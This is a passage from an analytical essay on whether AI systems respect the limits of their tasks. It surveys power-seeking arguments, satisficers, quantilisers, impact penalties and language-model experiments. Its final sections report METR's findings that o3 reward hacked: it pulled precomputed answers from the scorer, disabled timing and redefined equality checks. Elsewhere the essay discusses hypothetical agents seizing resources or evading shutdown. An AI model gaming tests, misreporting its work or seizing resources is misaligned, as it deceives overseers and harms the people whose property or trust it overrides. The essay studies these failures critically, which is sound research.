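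The lean towards power has a limit, because Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. His proof compares two abilities. If there are ten possible outcomes, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that scores nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first ability, which gives it an expected score of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that scores one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9.

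A paperclip machine with a modest goal is more like the agent that is easy to please. Any future with ten sound paperclips satisfies it, and power is useful to it mainly as protection against the few futures without them. Tarsney thinks near-absolute power would tempt most maximisers unless seeking it meant giving up a lot or their prospects without it were already very good. The second exception applies to the machine, since it would probably get its ten clips anyway.

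In his risk example, an agent can keep its present position or make a bid for complete control. Failure scores 0 and success scores 1, so if *p* is the chance of failure, the bid has an expected score of 1 − *p*. An agent that now has a 10% chance of reaching its goal should make the bid if the chance of failure is below 90%. For a paperclip machine that is 99% sure it has reached its goal, the chance of failure must be below 1%. After six recounts, it must be below about 0.016%, or roughly 1 in 6,400.

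When a modest goal is nearly achieved, drastic action that could endanger it is therefore not worth the risk, even for a maximiser. The machine holds back only because of the risk to the paperclips, and gives no weight to the risk to anyone else. It would lose this reason for restraint if it became so capable that a bid for control was practically certain to succeed, or if it found a harmful action that could not reduce the number of clips. Restraint that depends on the risk of failure would weaken as capability rose, which counts against expecting capable systems to restrain themselves.

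Tarsney expects his results to predict little in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky, and to predict more if some AI systems could realistically obtain it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that real systems will have random goals, or that training will fail to remove a tendency to seek power.

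Replying to critics of their work on AI survival, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if nobody knows anything about an AI's goals. They suggest assuming more about its surroundings instead. If people constantly destroy AI systems to replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, then a desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe. This revision is reasonable, but it applies mainly to systems that still have goals after they finish their task.

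### Language models with a target to keep to

These arguments concern idealised agents. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models given a target level would stay near it or drift into maximising. It ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step the model read a few numbers describing its situation, replied with how much to consume or harvest, and then saw its reward.

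One task was homeostasis, which means keeping a bodily measure near a set level, as an animal does with its temperature. Food was unlimited, and random events pushed the level up or down. Eating too much or too little lowered the reward. A second version had two such measures, each with its own target and its own food. In a third task, the model harvested from a stock of potatoes that grew back more slowly the more the model took. The last task had two goods with no upper target. Each extra unit of a good added less reward than the one before, and the model could harvest only ten units per step across both goods.

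Both models mostly managed a single target. With two targets, they often kept the levels steady for a while, then began consuming far too much for one target and sometimes neglected the other. One model began eating more at each successive step. In the potato task, neither model exhausted the stock, although one harvested so much that it slowed regrowth and the other left potatoes unharvested.

In the last task, the models often put everything into one good. If, for example, the reward for each good were the square root of the amount collected, ten units of one good would earn about 3.2, while five of each would earn about 4.5. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models that balancing the two goods would earn more, the models did much better, though some trials still went wrong.

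*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the experiments, reports that the models stayed on target to the end in some trials. When a model went wrong, it usually didn't recover. The models' context window, the amount of text they can take into account at once, was far from full, so the authors doubt that the models failed because they ran out of memory.

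The models in *BioBlue* lowered their own reward by overconsuming, whereas a competent maximiser would have stayed on target. This differs from the runaway AI Bostrom described, which goes too far because it reasons correctly from its goal, though the two look similar from the outside. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may start copying its own recent answers, fall back on a habit of maximising learned in reinforcement learning, or have trouble keeping track of two objectives. They leave open whether the problem is a lack of capability or a bias from training. If it is a lack of capability, more capable models should overconsume less.

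The experiments are too small to settle much. The first version of the paper gives no overall failure rates. The authors prefer individual logs because the failures start at different steps and favour different objectives, which averages would hide. That is a fair reason to show logs, but it remains unclear how often the models failed. Every prompt also ended by telling the model to optimise for the best rewards, which may have encouraged maximising. Both models are much less capable than those of 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication on newer ones. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a follow-up proposal by Pihlakas, aims to find when and why models collapse into maximising a single objective.

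Even so, the difference between one target and two matters for the paperclip order. Ten clips is one target, a wire budget adds a second quantity to track, and an electricity limit adds a third. If the *BioBlue* pattern holds more widely, a system might make only the ten clips ordered but lose track of the other limits, particularly on a long job.

*SimulCost* (2026) provides newer evidence about stopping. In this benchmark, language models choose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some kept looking for the best answer after reaching one that was accurate enough, although they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. Others chose much finer settings than the task needed. Models also sometimes made the opposite mistake, stopping at the first acceptable answer and missing a cheaper one. The experts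 concluded that the models were poor at judging when a result was good enough to stop. The recounting machine stops after six counts because the cost is part of its score, whereas these models had only been told about the cost.

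## How hard is it to build a limit in?

Kruel thought that anyone able to build a self-improving machine would find it very easy to build in limits. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made a much more developed case for a similar view. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and he thought ordinary engineering would produce those limits.

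### Limits as ordinary engineering

Drexler's favourite example is translation, where a system takes in text and returns text. Knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry would improve its translations but give it no reason to do anything else. Customers also want their translations quickly and cheaply, so developers have a reason to train the system for efficiency as well as quality. Stopping to gather computers or improve itself would make the system slower and more expensive.

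Drexler argued that if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Resources and self-preservation help with goals of indefinite scope and duration, but Drexler thought that essentially all practical tasks were bounded or could be. Even self-improvement could be divided into bounded tasks. Some services would design better AI components and others would test them, each with its own budget and deadline, so the technology would improve itself without any single system doing so.

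Drexler also argued that optimising a system for one task narrows what it can do. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. If abilities unrelated to the task, including the ability to think up perverse plans, cost money, developers who care about cost will leave them out.

The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 partly fit this picture. A user assigns a task, the task usually ends, and somebody pays for the computing. OpenAI's suggested form for recording an agent's scope is much like what Drexler's report describes. But the race car is a poor comparison, because developers train one general model and sell it for many purposes. An agent used to fix a bug may also be able to write a persuasive email or get around a permission check. Leaving those abilities out would save little, because other customers want them.

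Drexler held that a system could learn broadly without acquiring broad goals, so he did not rely on ignorance alone. He expected optimisation to reduce risk when the objective was bounded and penalised the system for using resources and for unintended effects on people. A budget stated in a prompt is not a penalty of this kind, and some models in *SimulCost* overspent despite being told about the cost. Limits are harder to build in for long jobs, because an agent that works for days will meet more situations that its instructions don't cover.

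Drexler conceded that he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. People might also deliberately build agents with open-ended goals such as making money. He noted that manipulating the news or crashing a power grid could raise the value of a short position, a bet that a price will fall.

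Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, accept that an AI system can write fairly simple code and be safe. They worry about work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, so people can specify only the result. They argue that a system that reaches the result despite unforeseen obstacles will be well described as pursuing that result. They expect current training to specify the system's goals very imprecisely.

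Drexler would divide a large research project into many bounded jobs. Whether this works depends on how finely people can divide research before coordinating the jobs becomes the hard part, and neither side settles that. Drexler called it an open question how many tasks follow the pattern of translation. His case is strong for filling an order for ten paperclips and much weaker for curing cancer.

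### A price for everything that matters

The simplest way to build in Drexler's charges is a penalty term, which subtracts from the system's score for each thing it uses or damages, as in the recounting example. It works well for resource use and damage that somebody has thought of and can measure.

An incomplete list of penalties can do harm. Suppose the firm's own machine and the neighbour's each offer a 0.95 chance of ten paperclips by noon, so a maximiser is indifferent between them. The firm then subtracts 0.01 from its system's score for using electricity, as measured by the firm's own meter. Using the firm's machine now scores 0.94, while using the neighbour's still scores 0.95, so the system has a reason to take over the neighbour's machine. The firm can add a penalty for that too, but only once somebody has thought of it.

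A hard budget avoids prices by ending the run when the money is gone, but it also changes how the system behaves before then. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of continuing, multiplied by the chance that the agent still has a budget afterwards. Such an agent may accept a smaller reward now to improve its chance of continuing. A designer who only wanted to cap spending would therefore also change the agent's attitude to risk.

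### Content with enough

Another way to avoid endless recounting is to build a satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores well enough. Stuart Armstrong examined this design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The agent in his example gets one point per paperclip and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least nine, so a 90% probability of having made ten paperclips is enough.

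The rule does not determine which acceptable plan the agent takes. A commenter expected a satisficer to choose a certain 20 paperclips over a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. But both plans meet the threshold, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. By the same reasoning, a plan to strip a continent for wire is as acceptable under the rule as a plan to buy some from a shop.

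Armstrong's main worry was that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach the target.

A commenter called BruceyB gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss Sally expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and average nine, so Sally has to become one before the toss. Another commenter replied that she could choose her whole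 strategy in advance and plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong accepted this, but took it to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser.

He concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their makers manage to ban every version of this trick. That seems too strong for a machine told to make ten paperclips. Sally rewrites herself because her ordinary plans fall short of her threshold. A machine whose ordinary plan has a 95% chance of success already meets a 90% threshold. Becoming a maximiser would also be acceptable, but the machine has no particular reason to do it. It has more reason when the target is harder, because fewer ordinary plans are good enough.

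Attempts to repair the rule create new problems. One repair is to stop counting paperclips after the ninth. The agent would then reject a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, which satisfies Armstrong's agent because it averages ten. But an agent with a capped count is a maximiser again, and could recount its nine paperclips forever. Another repair requires the agent never to let its expected score later fall below the threshold. Someone in the thread pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its estimate. Stopping the satisficer from rewriting itself would not be enough either, because it could build a separate maximiser to fetch the paperclips, and that maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

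### Choosing from what people already do

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule for choosing among good plans, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as a list of plans weighted by how likely a person is to carry out each one. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do.

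Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before. In general, for any plan *a*,

chance that the quantiliser picks *a* ≤ (chance of *a* under the trusted distribution) / *q*

The same factor limits expected harm of any kind, including harms nobody thought to measure. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause a particular disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 causes it at most one time in ten thousand. A cost term gives no such protection against harms missing from its list.

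Taylor's rule also addresses Armstrong's worry, provided people asked to make paperclips rarely build a maximiser. Building one may have a very high expected score, but the quantiliser will seldom draw that plan because it is so rare in the distribution.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the distribution. It also weakens when the system makes many separate choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a theft takes three steps, and a person would take each step one time in a hundred. A person would complete all three only one time in a million. But a quantiliser that chooses the steps separately, with *q* = 0.01, is certain to commit the theft if each step scores best when it comes up. Choosing the whole plan in a single draw restores the bound, but then somebody must supply a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is hard for a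 job that lasts weeks.

Quantilisers face a more basic difficulty when ordinary plans almost never work. Barnett and Gillen define hard tasks partly as those in which only a tiny share of possible action sequences succeeds. If one plan in a million would succeed, *q* has to be about one in a million for the quantiliser to succeed reliably. The bound then allows a disaster to become a million times as likely, so it gives no protection against a one-in-a-million disaster. Quantilisers can therefore do a familiar job rather well but are poor at doing anything unprecedented.

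### Charging for changes in what the agent can do

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted a penalty that did not depend on a list of side effects. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to do other things:

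score(*a*) = R(*a*) − λ × Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*a*) − Q*ᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ Q*ᵢ*(nothing)

R(*a*) is the reward for the task itself. Each Q*ᵢ* is the most reward the agent could collect on another task *i* after the action. "Nothing" means doing nothing at that moment. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

Designers have to set up the comparison with doing nothing carefully. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. If the designers compare the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the vase in that world is broken, so the robot is penalized for as long as the real vase stays intact. It can rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with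 doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

The other tasks don't have to resemble anything people care about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated tasks were enough to discourage side effects. Their explanation is that damage tends to affect many abilities at once. For example, wedging a crate in a corner affects every task that involves the crate.

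The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off becomes more able to do other tasks than it would have been after shutdown, so the penalty should apply. In principle, the same formula would also penalize hoarding money or self-improvement, so it applies to several kinds of scope.

The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. The agent would shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately looked like a small change. The unscaled penalty was 1 when it should have been 250, given the discount factor used in the experiments and an auxiliary task that rewards only staying on. Comparing outcomes several steps ahead gives a much larger penalty, if the agent can predict them accurately.

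The penalty can also be too strict. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the agent's ability to do anything else. Applying the penalty to an office agent would also require calculating how well it could perform 30 other tasks after each mouse click, which nobody can do.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing those calculations with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. An action's penalty grows with the difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them.

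Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm settles at or below a target the user chooses. This guarantee is useful for faulty code, but less so for a disaster that can happen only once, because the controller learns from harm after it has happened. The overseers also act from outside the agent, so the agent may be no more restrained than before.

### Recent proposals

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect satisficers or quantilisers to be worth the lost performance, because they weaken all of a system's planning. It also considers limiting how far ahead training rewards the system for planning. An overseer approves or disapproves of each step, and the system gets no extra reward for what the step makes possible later. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented some multi-step reward hacking, in which a system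 scores well in ways its designers did not intend. A crude version, however, could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make an agent wary of anything new. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a very large loss, −*L*, as possible. Suppose it has been earning about 0.9 a day and finds a new scheme that could earn 1. If it gives the scheme a 1% chance of losing 100, the expected reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so it keeps its current approach. When its prospects fall below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

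The agent's average performance provably catches up with that of its best mentor in the long run. Its pursuit of reward also provably never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. This guarantee might not cover a harm that takes a long description. The agent is an idealised reasoner, so the proofs show what a cautious design could achieve in principle, but not how to train one.

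Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out badly, people could offer it a modest payment to cooperate, which it would often prefer to a risky rebellion. One of the proposal's authors pointed out in Forethought's newsletter that this kind of caution is compatible with maximising expected utility, whereas how to train a quantiliser remains an open problem. A reader asked whether a powerful system would simply wait until nobody could stop it. That is a serious weakness, because the restraint depends on rebellion being risky, as it did in Tarsney's example.

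### Are limits hard only for maximisers?

Maximising makes gaps in a limit much more dangerous. A maximiser compares all the plans it can find, and a plan that exploits a gap may well score highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally models an agent whose makers give it an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected score will bring about a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about its makers' wishes. The paper also shows that even a brief description of those wishes can improve on present performance if the agent's capability is limited enough. This is a problem for Kruel, because a specification that worked well in a weak system could be disastrous in a strong one.

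The designs that avoid unrestricted maximising still need a standard of acceptable behaviour. Taylor's quantiliser takes it from what people usually do, Turner's penalty from a comparison with doing nothing, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent from its mentor. These standards are easier to supply than a complete list of limits. For example, a firm can record how its staff order wire without writing down that they don't steal it. However, the system then stays close to familiar behaviour. This is fine for making paperclips but may be useless for a problem that no familiar method solves.

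How hard it is to build in a limit depends on the limit and on the system. Capping the number of paperclips a machine makes is easy, and so is stopping it at noon, particularly if the clock is outside the machine. Ruling out every unacceptable way of making paperclips is hard when the machine is a maximiser, and the same is true of any system whose task requires methods nobody has tried. A system that does ordinary work by choosing among ordinary methods avoids much of this problem.

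Most of these designs would also have to be adopted on purpose, so they offer little support for restraint by default. The exception is the commercial pressure Drexler described, which favours quick, cheap systems. That pressure discourages waste the customer pays for, but it does much less to prevent harm to other people, which the customer doesn't pay for. Drexler hoped to fill this gap with AI models that predict human approval, trained on the enormous written record of what people do and what others think of it. Another system could consult such a model before acting, and so take account of objections its makers had never listed.

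## Would a system that understands what people mean act on that understanding?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought that a truly intelligent machine would hardly need the model of human approval that Drexler proposed. He reasoned that a machine able to outwit everyone on Earth could also work out what its makers had meant, and would notice when its plans conflicted with that. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that the best-known stories about disastrously literal machines contradict themselves.

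### The nanny that would not listen

The nanny of the title is a machine programmed to maximise human happiness. It decides that people would be happiest on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, and forces everyone onto one. In a similar story from MIRI, a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the machine in the story is described as superintelligent.

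He also revived an older dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that measures happiness with a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and so fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

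Loosemore traced these stories to a hidden assumption he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine can reach uncertain conclusions, but once it reaches one, it never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever people tell it. He thought no highly intelligent machine could follow it, because such a machine would know many reasons to distrust its own conclusions. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its knowledge goes out of date, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where a search happened to stop.

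He cited *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) as evidence that people took the doctrine seriously. The paper describes an immensely powerful genie that recognises only precisely specified rules and values. He also imagined the nanny's programmers explaining to it that its reasoning can fail and that the drip is an example. He wrote that the story only works if the nanny replies that it doesn't care.

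If somebody built such a machine anyway, Loosemore expected it to discover the contradiction and redesign itself. It would become what he called a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many small parts adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single statement of a goal dominates. He counted about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and no generally intelligent machine of the logical kind. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted only that the redesigned machine would be less unstable and probably safer.

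Loosemore made the strongest claim for restraint by default, that even the worst-designed logical machine would never become the monster described in the stories.

### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2013, and he accepted the answer that Loosemore found absurd. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that its actions would depend on its goals, and that understanding a wish does not make it a goal. The machine could therefore know that its makers bitterly regretted their instructions and still carry them out.

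The paperclip machine shows the difference. Its honest plan had a 0.95 chance of success, against 0.97 if it also commandeered the neighbour's machine. Suppose it is 99% sure that the firm would object to the second plan. If it scores 1 for ten clips and 0 otherwise, commandeering has an expected score of

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.97

The firm's objection makes no difference, because the clips count equally either way. Suppose instead that the machine scores 1 only if ten clips exist and the firm would not object to how it made them. Commandeering's expected score falls to 0.01 × 0.97, or just under 0.01, while the honest plan's stays at 0.95. Even a 3% chance of an objection would be enough to put commandeering below the honest plan, since 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94.

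The machine knows the same things in both cases, and neither requires it to believe it is infallible. With the first score, it can doubt its camera, its count and its opinion of the firm, revise all of them when it learns more, and still take over the neighbour's machine. Doubting its own reasoning gives it a motive to look only for errors that might leave it with fewer paperclips. It has no motive for the redesign Loosemore predicted, because a version of itself that respected the firm's objections would deliver ten clips slightly less often and so would be worse by its present score.

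Loosemore's argument is stronger for machines whose makers include a check. He suggested "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them.

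The answer depends on how the makers write the check. If the machine scores higher when its programmers are satisfied, it can raise its score by altering them. Operating on them without approval would break a rule that forbids every step until the programmers have approved it. So Loosemore was right that not every kind of check leads to brain surgery. However, the machine might still word its request for approval misleadingly, and somebody has to build the rule in. Bensinger made much the same point about telling a machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". Makers who knew how to make a machine care about what they meant would have solved the problem, but that doesn't show the problem was easy.

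### Can a superintelligence be this stupid?

Some readers accused Loosemore of making his claim true by definition, as in the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. Someone claims that no Scotsman would do a certain thing, hears of one who did, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. Loosemore seemed to be saying that no true superintelligence would set up the dopamine drip.

Loosemore answered by comparing the nanny to a sea slug said to have bitten off a swimmer's leg. Someone who objects that no sea slug could do this is making a point about sea slugs, not playing with words, because a sea slug's soft mouth cannot bite through bone. He thought the nanny was just as impossible, since a machine that handled context so badly could not be superintelligent.

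Loosemore's sea slug defence is fair when there are independent grounds for thinking the machine in question is impossible. There are such grounds for a machine that cannot work out what people mean, because it would fail at anything that involved dealing with people. They don't apply to a machine that works out what people mean and then does something else. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand a victim's hopes very well but doesn't therefore want to fulfil them. The defence therefore works against a nanny that misunderstands, but not against Bensinger's machine, which understands perfectly.

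Hibbard's objection has the same limitation. In Yudkowsky's story, the superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face, but it was trying to raise the output of a separate network that measured happiness. That network had not improved since its training ended.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the related claim that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly build an intelligent machine and forget to include it. A capable machine does need this skill. The paperclip machine, for example, has to weigh speed against wasted wire. But the skill only applies to goals the machine already has, and being good at weighing those goals won't make the neighbour's interests one of them.

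Loosemore thought his opponents were the ones redefining intelligence, by reducing it to powerful optimisation. The choice of word matters less than either side supposed, because a machine that ignores intentions can still take the wire, even if only machines that respect them deserve to be called intelligent.

Loosemore's point about design is harder to dismiss. The argument that a system's goals are separate from its knowledge fits a machine that stores the two separately. A swarm of interacting parts may have no such division, so learning what people mean might change what it pursues. A modern neural network is much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine, although that alone doesn't show whether its knowledge would shape its goals or the reverse.

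### What language models change

Bensinger's second argument was about timing. He pictured developers writing a "seed" AI that would improve itself into a superintelligence. The finished machine would understand human values, but the developers would have to set the seed's goals before then. Telling the seed to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them wouldn't solve the problem, because neither the seed nor its developers could yet say what "better values" meant. Writing good software and understanding human values are different skills, so a seed might be able to start improving itself long before it understood human values.

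A language model already has a good idea of what people mean after pre-training, before its developers shape its goals. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to understand language this well so early.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. (He is not the Barnett of Barnett and Gillen.) He distinguished an AI that understands human values, but might lie or stay silent about them, from a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. He called finding such a function the value identification problem, and thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to solving it about as well as an ordinary person could. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what he meant, even when that differed from the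 literal meaning of his words. He didn't claim that it had solved the further problem of getting an AI to care about the answers.

One of Barnett's examples concerns the scope of a task. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

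Someone who had helped to write up the cauldron example for MIRI replied that it was a theoretical puzzle. Nobody knew how to write a simple formal description of an optimiser that would fill a bucket, stop, and cause no serious side effects, and the example was meant to get people working on this. The clarification is reasonable, and the trouble with satisficers suggests the puzzle was real. But it also means the example was never good evidence about how a trained language model would behave when asked to fetch water.

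Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to struggle to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting what people would approve of into their preferences. Barnett replied that he had never accused anyone of saying otherwise, and that his argument was about finding a function people could use.

Much of the dispute concerned Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device understands nothing, so the story can't show that an AI would misunderstand the request. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying the story was about how much information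 human values contain. All of that information would have to get into an AI's preferences, however well the AI could predict it.

One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that language models had made the message much shorter, because a program can now ask a model what is good. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another commenter thought this comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the background to the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making the decision and follow its reasoning.

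For ordinary tasks, Barnett's side has the stronger argument. A firm using a language model can leave a great deal unsaid, because the model can already infer that the neighbour's wire belongs to the neighbour. Kruel had believed that makers must specify a task exactly. A developer can also use one model to judge whether another has gone too far, without first listing every way it could.

The advantage shrinks when a very capable system searches for whatever the judge will approve, because it may find plans that the judge approves by mistake, as the smiley faces fooled Yudkowsky's network. One commenter accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty lies in making powerful systems care robustly. Such systems would have to apply those preferences correctly in new situations, have no competing aims, and keep to the preferences during long and determined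 work. This commenter would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist users' manipulation even without extra filters.

Yudkowsky added that makers would want to give a superintelligence values such as "low impact" and "soft optimization", meaning that it should change little and not push its goal to extremes. He thought models couldn't learn these values from people, who don't have them. Someone replied that people do write about them. Yudkowsky may be right about superintelligences, but finishing a job, staying within a budget and leaving other people's belongings alone are everyday habits that appear throughout human writing.

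Another participant asked how anyone could tell that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them. It would be circular to infer this from the model's initial training to predict text. A model's behavior when it knows it is going against someone's wishes is better evidence.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, came close to a direct test of this question before OpenAI released its o3 model. It gave o3 programming and AI research tasks and used a program to score the results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes raised its score by tampering with the test.

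In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that the scorer used to measure its running time. In another run, o3 redefined "equal" so that every comparison between its answer and the correct one came out true. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example similarly involves a clever system and a simple measure that it can exploit.

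The rates varied widely between tasks. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it found 39 cases in 128 runs, or about 30%. o3 reward hacked in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task, which asked it to speed up a script for training language models. The model could see the entire scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier, but those tasks were also harder.

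METR then showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-processor task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably thought that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to the script task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat.

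| Instruction added | Responses with a plan to cheat (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With only 20 responses per version, the differences between 14, 16 and 19 could easily be due to chance. But no instruction brought the rate near zero, and a model that had simply misunderstood the task should have cheated much less once told not to.

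There are other ways to read these results. METR suggests that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, and that the mention of Alzheimer's research probably looked contrived. The "no" also came after the plan, so it shows that o3 could judge the plan correctly when asked, but not that it did so while planning. However, some of its comments in the code openly described the trick, and the samples of its private reasoning that METR checked with OpenAI's help closely matched its answers.

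Whichever reading is right, understanding what the user wanted did not reliably stop the model from cheating. This counts against Loosemore more than most thought experiments do, because o3 is a neural network and not one of his logical machines. He could reply that o3 was far from superintelligent, but then he would need to explain why a more capable system would be more likely to act on what it understands. Human testers also understood the tasks and could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

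Because a model may not act on its own judgment, a second model could look for cheating, somewhat like Loosemore's checking code. METR considers using the second model's verdicts to train the first, but warns that this might teach the first model to cheat in ways the second misses. METR thinks fixing the scoring program whenever the second model finds a trick would be more robust, though harder.

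The result has held up in at least one repetition. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* ran the script task ten times with o3, and a language model judging the transcripts found reward hacking in every run. This judge had been tested on only a few examples. The repetition also used the task on which METR had found the highest rate of reward hacking, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

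The two newest Claude models in Kanchi's experiment did act in line with their understanding, at least where overstepping had a victim.

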